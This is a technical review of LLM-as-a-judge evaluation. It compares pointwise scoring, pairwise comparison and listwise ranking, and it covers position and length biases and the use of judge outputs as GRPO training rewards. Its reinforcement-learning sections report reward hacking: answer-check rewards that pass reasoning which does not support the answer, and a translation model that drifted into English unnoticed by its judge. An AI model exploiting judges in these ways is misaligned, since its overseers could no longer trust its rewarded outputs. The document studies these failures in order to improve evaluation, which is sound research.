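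Software may still return an estimate of the bias, but that estimate depends on an assumption, typically that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested a case where this was true by design, using answers padded with empty elaboration. With five judges that preferred elaborate answers, the method found 61% of the five best answers before correcting for the bias and 85% after. Taking a majority vote over both orders left the share at 61%. On a set of news summaries where people also preferred longer ones, the same kind of correction reduced the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

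One solution is to write the same content in a long and a short version and have the judge compare them. The versions differ only in length, so any preference measures the bias. Another is to collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected result agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labelled pairs, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting. However, even with 40 labels, it approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped.

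OSCAR can estimate a length effect without contradicting the proof because it gives each system one strength for all prompts, while the length of the system's answers varies from prompt to prompt. But if a system's longer answers really are better, the model will count some of that improvement as bias.

### Order effects in pointwise scoring

*FormalRewardBench* (2026) states that "pointwise evaluation is immune to position bias". This is true of candidate order, since the judge sees only one candidate. But the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the order of that list could also bias the judge.

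Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six judge models for position bias using a five-point rubric. They listed the score descriptions in ten orders, made up of the sequence 1 to 5, its four other rotations, and the reverse of each. Every score appears twice in every slot, so a judge without position bias would choose each slot 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve. For comparison, they had each answer scored ten times with the descriptions in the usual order and ten times with random orders.

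They then ranked four answers per prompt by their average scores. The table shows how often the judge chose the first and last slots when scoring news summaries, and how often the balanced orders and the usual order produced different top answers.

| Judge | First slot | Last slot | Top changed, MT-Bench | Top changed, Vicuna questions | Top changed, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
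| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 21.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 33.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for any position, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Pointwise scoring therefore has some order effects.

The size of the effect is less certain, because ties may explain some of the changes. With the sampling temperature at zero, repeated calls in the usual order give nearly identical whole-number scores, so two answers may both average 4. Averaging over ten different orders produces fractions, which can break the tie and change the top answer even if the judge has no bias between the two. Comparing one fixed order with another would be a cleaner test.

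When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions reduced the bias by only about 1%, while adding worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced it by 34%. Averaging over different orders did more to improve agreement with human ratings. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from averaging over ten, and five gave 87%, whereas ten calls with the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

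Candidate order matters again if the judge scores several outputs one after another in the same prompt. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three judges accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

If the best item is far enough ahead, shuffling the order and averaging the results will find it. A Williams square can help a little, because each item directly follows every other item equally often. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge with a strong position effect and made no clear difference for another.

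Averages can mislead when we compare two groups of items. Suppose each item has a strength, and the judge accepts it with probability σ(strength). Every item in group B has a strength of −0.5, so the judge accepts 38% of them. In group A, half the items have a strength of −2.5 and half have 1.5. Group A's average strength is also −0.5, but the judge accepts 45% of its items.

Li and Ding regard this as a bias and recommend comparing strengths estimated with a statistical model. Order doesn't cause the difference in the example, so shuffling won't remove it. Whether the difference is an error depends on the question. A funder who wants to know which group contains more acceptable proposals can use the acceptance rates as they are.

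## How well each method agrees with people and with known answers

Published results conflict on whether judge models are more accurate when scoring outputs or ranking them. Part of the conflict arises because a study may change the number of calls, the labels or the rule for ties along with the judging method.

### Running a fair comparison

A fair test gives each method the same judge model, outputs, criteria and labels. Small changes to the prompt can affect results as much as the choice of method. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a reference answer to a pointwise prompt raised average agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If only one method had a reference answer, the comparison would partly measure the effect of the reference.

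The methods should also have the same budget. To compare all pairs of six answers in both orders, the judge reads 60 answers, while one ballot or one round of scoring takes six. With the same amount of reading, the judge could produce ten ballots or score every answer ten times. Extra calls can make up for a weaker judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) combined eight samples per judgement on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with four answers each. A mini model with added criteria matched the full-size model's score of 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost.

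How people gave their labels may also matter. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators assessed the look of images by comparing them and by rating them. On the same 612 pairs, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for preferences derived from ratings. Comparison labels are therefore less noisy, but they might also favour judges that compare.

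The rule for ties can change the result most of all. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five judge models evaluated 403 pairs of answers, in which one answer used personal information about the user appropriately and the other didn't. Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, while pairwise comparison was right 89.0% of the time. But 35.9% of the scored pairs tied, so only 1.1% were wrong. The pairwise judges chose the same answer in both orders for 90.5% of pairs. Treating the other 9.5% as ties gives these results:

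| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy if ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% | 81.0% |
| Pairwise comparison | 84.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 89.0% |

Pairwise comparison leads separate scoring by 21 points if ties count as errors and by 8 if they count as half right, but it picked the wrong answer nearly six times as often. It is the better choice for someone who must pick an answer every time, though someone who can pass ties to a person might prefer scoring. If a study reports the right, tied and wrong shares separately, readers can decide for themselves how to count ties.

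### GPT-4o on answers that people had compared

Wang and colleagues tested all three methods on MT-Bench, where people had compared six models' answers to 160 prompts. They measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs, out of 1,814, for which every person chose the same winner. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, with half credit for ties. The scores use a nine-point scale.

| Method | With an explanation first | Without |
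|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, most likely score | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Pointwise, mean score | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Two answers scored in one prompt, mean | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Pairwise ranking, mean | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Direct list of all six | – | 86.8% |

Every method in the table that showed GPT-4o more than one answer at a time beat pointwise scoring. The direct list did about as well as pairwise ranking, although for six answers it requires a tenth of the reading that comparing every pair does.

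Ties explain much of why pointwise scoring does worse. When GPT-4o scored outputs without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 21% of pairs, were right on about 70% and were wrong on 9%. If ties counted as errors, the direct list's lead over the most likely score would grow from about 6 points to nearly 17. Llama 3.1 8B's scores tied on 45% of pairs but were wrong on less than 6%.

A finer scale narrows the gap. When GPT-4o gave an explanation first and then scored on a 99-level scale, its mean score, rounded to a whole number, tied on only 2% of pairs and reached 85.1%. That is 1.7 points below the direct list, while the best nine-point result in the table is 3.2 points below.

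The remaining differences are small for a test of this size. The gap between the direct list and the best pairwise result is half a percentage point, or about six pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point even if all the pairs are independent, and pairs from the same prompt are not.

The advantage of comparing also depends on the task. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with manually checked labels, GPT-4o's accuracy without an explanation was as follows:

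| Category | Pointwise, mean score | Pairwise ranking, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Hard chat | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| Reasoning | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Average | 88.0% | 90.5% |

The largest gain was on reasoning, which covers maths and code, possibly because contradictions between two solutions expose errors. Comparison didn't help on hard chat, which includes pairs where the worse answer is attractive but doesn't follow the instructions.

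### Listing pairwise preferences before the ranking

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o state a preference for every pair before writing its list. This made the list less accurate but reduced position bias, which they measured as the correlation between how far apart two answers were in the prompt and the judge's preference between them.

| Data set | Measure | Direct list | List after pairwise preferences | The preferences themselves |
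|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Accuracy | 86.8% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| MT-Bench | Position bias | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| RM-Bench | Accuracy | 69.9% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| RM-Bench | Position bias | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Nectar | Accuracy | 86.1% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Nectar | Position bias | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

The direct list had the most position bias but also the best accuracy on all three data sets. Shuffling can reduce position bias across prompts, so the direct list is usually the better choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that stating the preferences first has a similar effect to writing an explanation first.

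RM-Bench is the hardest of the three. Each of its 1,327 prompts has three good answers and three bad ones, written in different styles, and the difference in content is often subtle. GPT-4o's direct list got 69.9% of the good–bad pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues didn't try pointwise scoring on RM-Bench or Nectar, so their evidence that lists do better than scores comes only from MT-Bench.

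The Nectar figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the pairs by comparing each pair in both orders, so 86.1% is how often GPT-4o's list agreed with its own separate verdicts. If GPT-4o prefers long answers in both formats, the shared error counts as agreement.

Labels from a different company's model would only partly solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench between leading judges from different providers, about the same as between two Gemini judges. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

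### Smaller judges

The three smaller judges that Wang and colleagues tested often did better with pointwise scoring than with pairwise ranking. The table compares mean scores given without an explanation to pairwise rankings given with one. These are generally the better settings for each method with these models.

| Judge | Data | Pointwise | Two answers scored in one prompt | Pairwise ranking |
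|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 81.5% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | RewardBench | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 74.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | RewardBench | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | MT-Bench | 81.6% | 80.9% | 75.4% |

Pointwise scoring beat pairwise ranking in all six rows. But Mistral did best on MT-Bench when it read both answers and scored each, so reading two answers together doesn't seem to fully explain why pairwise ranking did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models need an intermediate reasoning step before they can compare answers, and that giving two scores provides it.

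Without an explanation, Prometheus's pairwise accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than weak judgement was probably involved.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* found no such advantage for scores on RewardBench 2. Its 13 models each chose the best of four answers to 1,313 prompts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

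| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 32.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.9% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 23.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.7% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Average of 13 models | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

The best method depends on the model family. On lists, the two Qwen3 models in the table did much worse than guessing. This fits that family's many unusable replies, which the study counts as errors. Wang and colleagues avoided unusable replies from the small models by starting the replies for them, for example with "Rating A:", and then reading the token probabilities.

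Pointwise scoring did best of the three methods when the same study increased the number of answers from four to 16. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and five small judges picked one. The listwise and pairwise judges sometimes chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. At the study's length limit, 16 answers can total nearly 33,000 tokens, which is a lot for a small judge to compare. The answers were also more alike than those in RewardBench 2, which came from more than 40 models.

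### Whether a finer scale closes the gap

Early studies of search found that language models ranked documents better than they scored them, but the scores were usually just "relevant" or "not relevant". *Likert or Not* tested whether that scale was the real problem. A keyword search supplied 100 documents per query, and the judges read the first 300 words of each. The listwise judges ranked 20 documents at a time. Averaging GPT-4o's nDCG@10, the measure of how good the top ten results are, over ten public data sets gives:

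| Method | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2-point scale | 52.7 |
| 3-point scale | 55.8 |
| 5-point scale | 56.8 |
| 7-point scale | 57.4 |
| 11-point scale | 57.1 |
| Listwise ranking, sliding window | 58.5 |

Moving from 2 points to 11 closed about three quarters of the gap, and most of that improvement came by the fifth point. The study then compared the 11-point scale with listwise ranking on three more models:

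| Judge | 11-point scale | Listwise ranking, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.1 | 58.2 |

Listwise ranking was significantly better in nine of the 40 combinations of model and data set, all on the same three data sets. The methods may still differ in the other 31. On one set of web searches, for example, Llama scored 69.2 with pointwise scoring and 75.4 with the sliding window, but the difference wasn't significant.

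Listwise ranking did better on data that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. For 334 questions about US tax and accounting, experts labelled documents and passages from a private collection. Listwise ranking was significantly better in every case but one. With the sliding window, it led by 2 to 3 points for GPT-4o and Claude, and by about 6 for Llama. *Likert or Not* argues that test data seen in training could hide a real difference, since a judge that had memorised the answers would do well with either method. But the private questions all come from one specialist field, so the subject could explain the difference instead.

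The study also tested absolute level, meaning whether scores separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones even when they come from different searches. In a combined prompt, the judge ranked the documents and scored each from 0 to 10. On two measures of this separation, the combined prompt did significantly worse than separate scoring in 15 and 17 of the 40 cases, and better in 10. On a set of Covid searches, the chance that GPT-4o scored a relevant document above an irrelevant one fell from 89% to 81% with the sliding window. On scientific claims, it rose from 92% to 98%.

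Asking for scores as well barely affected the ranking. For GPT-4o, it made the ranking significantly worse on only one of the ten public data sets, by less than one point. An evaluator can collect rankings and scores in one call, but shouldn't assume that these scores are as well calibrated as scores collected separately.

### Whether comparison makes judges easier to sway

Comparing answers draws attention to their differences, including irrelevant ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open judge models on answers rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, while the pointwise judges used a seven-point scale.

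In the MT-Bench test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answer the judge had originally rated as worse and counted how often the judge then preferred it. In a second test, both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, which a program could check, but one had the distracting style. A judge that assessed only the formatting should have declared a tie.

| Judge | Preference changed, scores | Preference changed, pairs | Ties on equal answers, scores | Ties on equal answers, pairs |
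|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Pairwise preferences changed about 35% of the time and scores about 9%. The larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

The MT-Bench figures don't measure accuracy, as Tripathi and colleagues point out. Some rewrites may have improved an answer, since users could reasonably prefer a more polite or confident reply. A coarse scale also hides small changes, and a judge that gave every answer a 5 would be useless even though its preference would never change.

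*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that Gemini, when comparing speech recordings in pairs, preferred a louder recording and disliked a quieter one. When it scored each recording alone, loudness had no significant effect on the scores. The paper's interpretation is that noise in the scores hid the preference.

The formatting test offers better evidence that scores are more robust. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions, made them more assertive, and had the two larger judges compare them with an unmodified answer that followed all three. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy based on scores hardly changed, so the scores were not simply insensitive to differences between the answers. This result applies to criteria that a judge can check one answer at a time, and may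 not hold for depth or helpfulness.

Three-way rankings are also vulnerable to irrelevant alternatives. In the same study, Llama 3 judges ranked chatbot answers A and B with a third answer, C, and then with D in its place. When A and B came before the third answer in the prompt, their relative order changed on 10.5% of prompts for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the third answer came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the order changes when a judge ranks the same three answers twice, so some of these reversals may be random.

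### Results with newer judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the full MT-Bench comparison with 2026 judges, but several newer studies compare two or three of the methods. Most favour comparing outputs over scoring each one alone. Landesberg found this for GPT-5 on pairs of chatbot answers, where tied scores were again the main weakness of scoring.

A more capable judge may be worse at scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges evaluated descriptions of situations for which the researchers could calculate the true future reward. With ties counted as half correct, both judges were more accurate when they compared two descriptions than when they scored each one. The stronger judge, Flash, was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. When scoring, Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied. Only 2.7%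 of pairs tied in its rankings.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash on people's emotional ratings of news items. A scale built from five judges' pairwise comparisons agreed with the ratings 2.0 to 5.6 points more often than direct scoring by either model alone. The extra judges could account for most of the smallest gaps, since pairwise results from either model alone were up to 2 points less accurate than those from all five judges together.

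Scores and comparisons differ in how reliably they separate systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 items, using four judges and showing each pair in both orders. It estimated how closely one judge's ranking would match a ranking by all similar judges if the number of items were unlimited, with 1 as a perfect match. The estimate was 0.986 for pairwise judging and 0.600 to 0.798 for pointwise rubrics, though high reliability doesn't guarantee agreement with people. When pairs were shown in only one order, the pairwise test had a bias 1.23 times the typical difference it was meant to detect.

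Fewer recent studies have tested listwise ranking. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), GPT-5-mini ranked texts by how biased they were, and a Bradley-Terry model combined the lists. The results were about as good as direct scoring overall and better on the most critical and discriminatory texts. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) had two judges rank mobile apps that different models had built. The judges' Borda rankings of the models had a Kendall's τ of 0.867 and differed only in the order of two models in the middle. The benchmark excluded GPT-5.1 as a judge because that model didn't follow the ranking instructions literally, so even a newer model may need a format check.

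### What accounts for the conflict

The choice of pairs explains much of the disagreement. Every MT-Bench pair in the accuracy test by Wang and colleagues has a clear winner, so a tie is never fully correct. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, both answers are equally good, so only a tie is correct. A method that often gives ties will therefore score poorly on the first test and very well on the second.

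The share of equal pairs in a test set affects which method is more accurate overall. In *PersEvalBench*, on pairs with a winner, scoring is right 63% of the time and comparison 84%. For equal pairs, a rough calculation can use the average tie rates from the formatting test, 88% for scoring and 5% for comparison. If a correct tie counts as a success and a wrong one as an error, the two methods are equally accurate when about a fifth of the pairs are equal, and scoring is more accurate above that. The exact threshold means little because these numbers come from different judges and tasks, but real test sets can easily contain that many near-ties.

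Forcing a choice on such pairs produces unstable winners. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners, but often changed their choices when they repeated the comparison.

The scale also matters because judges leave much of it unused. In the scientific parts of *Before the Action* (2026), 95% to 98% of rubric scores were 4 or higher out of 5. Kendall's τ between the model rankings from scores and those from pairwise comparisons was 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the subject. Without human labels, we can't tell which method was right. On search results and MT-Bench, which have labels, a finer scale removed only part of the advantage of ranking.

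Judge size accounts for the difference between GPT-4o and the small models in the MT-Bench and RewardBench tests, but it doesn't reliably predict which method will work better. Among the large models in *Likert or Not*, Llama 3.1 405B gained from ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with scores on the public data. Among the small models on RewardBench 2, the best method differed even between models of the same size, partly because some models often gave unusable replies. An evaluator choosing a method for a small judge should therefore count unusable replies before comparing accuracy.

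Labels can also measure the wrong thing. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* found that much of the apparent error came from a mismatch between the goal in the judge's prompt and the reward that the researchers used as the true answer, so a reasonable choice could count as wrong. The simplest way to find out whether the judge or the label is wrong is to read a sample of the disagreements.

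## Using scores or ranks as training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. In group-based methods, an output's reward matters only relative to the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, often eight. A judge, a reward model or a program gives each output a reward r, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

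advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

### What standardised rewards keep

The table compares advantages based on scores with advantages based on ranks. The ranks are normalised Borda scores with half a point for each tie, so the four outputs get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in every row.

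| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 8, 7 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 9, 5, 5, 1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 9, 8, 8, 1 | 0.78, 0.47, 0.47, −1.72 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Subtracting the mean removes the absolute level, so the first two rows have the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the margins, so the third row matches them too. After both steps, only the relative sizes of the gaps within a group remain, so using ranks instead of scores loses much less information here than in a pass-mark test.

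In the last row, the scores mainly train the model to avoid the very bad output. They also shrink the difference between the best output and the next two from 1.41 to 0.31. As with Borda totals, whether this is better than using ranks depends on whether the very bad output deserved its score of 1.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The scores 9, 8, 8 and 7 then give advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1, while 9, 5, 5 and 1 give 4, 0, 0 and −4. Both groups have the same ranks, so replacing scores with ranks discards more information in these versions than in those that divide.

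If every output in a group gets the same score as its reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Answer checking has the same problem when a group is all correct or all wrong. In a test reported in *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 40% of prompts had mixed results late in training.

### Replacing a reward model's scores with ranks

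In experiments on summaries and chat, *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of discarding margins by keeping the same reward model and changing only how training uses its scores. The method gives the best output in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with the others equally spaced between them.

Models of three sizes were trained with ranks and with standardised scores as rewards, and GPT-5 then compared the results. At the end of training, the models trained on ranks won 54% of comparisons on average, ranging from 49% to 59% depending on the model, task and sampling temperature. They also reached the best validation reward of the models trained on scores in about half as many steps.

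Some of this improvement may come from larger updates. With eight outputs per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 for these ranks, compared with 1 for standardised scores. Choi and colleagues noted this difference and found that their method moved the model away from its starting point faster. Scaling the rank advantages down to the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from the ranks themselves.

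Niu and colleagues made a similar comparison on writing tasks, but they converted the ranks to normalised Borda scores before computing advantages. Switching from scores to ranks raised the trained model's result on a 100-point writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Discarding margins doesn't seem to hurt in these tests and may help a little.

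### Ranking only the correct answers

A program that checks final answers can reward bad reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model derives −11 and then gives 10 as its answer. Because 10 is correct, the output gets the full reward.

The method combines an answer check with a ranking. A 7-billion-parameter model that can read images writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program scores each solution 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, then reads all the correct solutions together and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. Each correct solution gets a ranking reward equal to its normalised Borda score minus the average, which is always 0.5. Wrong solutions get no ranking reward.

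Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C in the second tier, and D last:

| Solution | Answer check | Ranking reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each of the four wrong solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

With the answer check alone, D would have an advantage of 1, like the other correct solutions. Here, training doesn't make it more likely. If five or more of the eight were correct, a correct solution alone in last place would have a negative advantage, so training would make it less likely. Niu and colleagues prevent this in their own method by not letting a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001.

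Jia and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model checked whether the reasoning supported the final answer.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Correct but unsupported | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer check | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer check and a reward model for each step | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
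| Answer check and pointwise judge | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer check and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Answer checking alone produced more correct answers, but nearly all of the increase came from answers that the reasoning didn't support. Both the pointwise judge and the ranking largely fixed this. The ranking beat the pointwise judge by 2.4 points, of which 2.1 came from more correct answers. Measured by benchmark, more than half of the lead came from WeMath, and on the other four the lead averaged 1.3 points.

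#### Was the comparison fair?

The two judges differed in how they treated wrong solutions, as well as in whether they read the solutions together. The pointwise judge scored all eight solutions from 0 to 1, including the wrong ones, so a wrong solution with convincing reasoning could score almost as high as a correct one with poor reasoning. Under the ranking method, wrong solutions always got 0 and correct ones got at least 0.5.

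The ranking may also have had more influence on training, because a ranking without ties always uses the full range from 0 to 1, while pointwise scores for good solutions may all fall between 0.8 and 1. In addition, only the ranking prompt included the reference answer.

Such differences can affect the trained model's accuracy. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model on a weighted sum of an answer check and a reward model's score. Average accuracy was 37.5% with equal weights and 39.5% when the answer check had 80% of the weight. That 2-point difference is nearly as large as the ranking's lead over the pointwise judge. A fairer test would use the pointwise judge to score only the correct solutions, then centre those scores and scale them to the same spread as the ranks.

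Jia and colleagues report one result for each method in the main comparison, with no error bars. An appendix on training data describes another answer-checking run on the same problems, which ended at 49.9%, compared with 47.4% in the main comparison. This 2.5-point difference suggests that results could vary between runs by as much as the ranking's lead over the pointwise judge, though the set-ups may have differed slightly. The ranking's lead over answer checking is more convincing because it is still 4.8 points against the better run.

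#### Four ways to turn ranks into rewards

Jia and colleagues tried three other rules for converting ranks into rewards. One uses exponential decay, one spaces the tiers evenly, and one rescales 1/r to run from 0 to 1. For four solutions without ties, the last rule gives 1, 0.33, 0.11 and 0, while the normalised Borda score gives 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The share of correct and supported answers ranged from 53.24% to 54.72%, and the Borda rule scored highest. The differences are too small to show which rule is best without repeated runs. But all four results are above the 52.3% for pointwise judging, so ranking's lead is less likely to be due to one lucky run.

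#### Stability of the rewards

To measure random variation, Jia and colleagues had the judge evaluate the same outputs four times, using 500 prompts with eight outputs each. The average variance of an output's reward was 0.026 for pointwise scores and 0.016 for rankings.

This comparison favours the ranking because the ranking reward for a wrong solution is always 0 and can't vary. If the average includes wrong solutions, as the description suggests, the result depends on how many there were. If fewer than about 60% of solutions were correct, the rewards for the solutions the judge ranked would have varied more than the pointwise scores.

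Variance also depends on the scale, so a better measure would compare the variation between repeated calls with the differences between outputs in the same group.

### Reward models that read several outputs

Niu and colleagues also trained a reward model to rank four outputs at a time, so it ranks a group of eight as two lists of four. A writing model trained with it scored 81.3 on the writing benchmark, compared with 74.7 for one trained with the better of the two existing reward models, with its scores converted to ranks.

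That gain is much larger than the one from converting scores to ranks, but reading the outputs together may not be the main reason. The ranking model was trained on new data, with some labels from a stronger language model, while the other two reward models already existed. A pointwise model trained on the same data would have been a better comparison.

On maths problems, Niu and colleagues tested a control that ranked correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% for ordinary GRPO, 37.5% for the random order and 38.0% for the ranking model. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require judging quality. They attribute the random order's gain to ranking correct answers first, but ordinary GRPO already gives correct answers higher rewards, so this explanation is incomplete.

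The benefit also depended on group size. With eight outputs per prompt, their method averaged 55.3% on a wider set of maths benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for GRPO. With 16, both averaged 55.4%. A larger group is more likely to contain both correct and wrong answers, so answer checking leaves fewer prompts without a training signal.

#### GRRM for translation

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *GRRM*, building two translation judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pointwise judge scores each translation separately. The other, GRRM, reads up to four together, writes a comparison and returns a ranking with a score for each translation, which keeps some information about margins. GRRM was also more accurate outside training, ordering 64.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 48.6% for the pointwise judge.

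They then used each judge to train a translation model. The table shows how a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the trained models out of 100. CometKiwi is an existing pointwise measure of translation quality.

| Training reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
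| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The pointwise judge did almost as well as GRRM for translations into English. For other target languages, the model trained on its scores often wrote in English, and the judge didn't penalise this. CometKiwi also scores each translation separately but didn't cause this problem, so pointwise scoring alone can't explain it. A simple language-checking program would have detected the wrong language.

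GRRM led by about 3 points on English translations of a harder set of Chinese texts with idioms and slang. This may be a better estimate of its advantage when both models write in the right language. But some of that lead could come from better training labels, because Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the translations together for GRRM and one at a time for the pointwise judge, and its joint judgements agreed better with human rankings.

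### Cost and changing groups

Part of the argument for pointwise rewards is that they take far fewer model calls than comparing all pairs. Comparing each output with only a few others also reduces the number of calls, but *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes that the reward then depends on which others the developer chooses.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a pointwise judge on pairwise preferences. The judge needs 8 calls for a group of eight outputs, while one of the two pairwise judges tested needs 32. A model trained with the pointwise judge scored 54.0% on a set of exam questions, up from 47.9% before training. Averaging the judge's scores over four calls per output raised the result to 56.6%, higher than the models trained with either pairwise judge.

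These savings are relative to pairwise judging, not listwise ranking. Niu and colleagues estimated that 100 training steps took 79.1 GPU hours with their ranking model, 85.5 with a pointwise reward model and 72.8 with answer checking alone.

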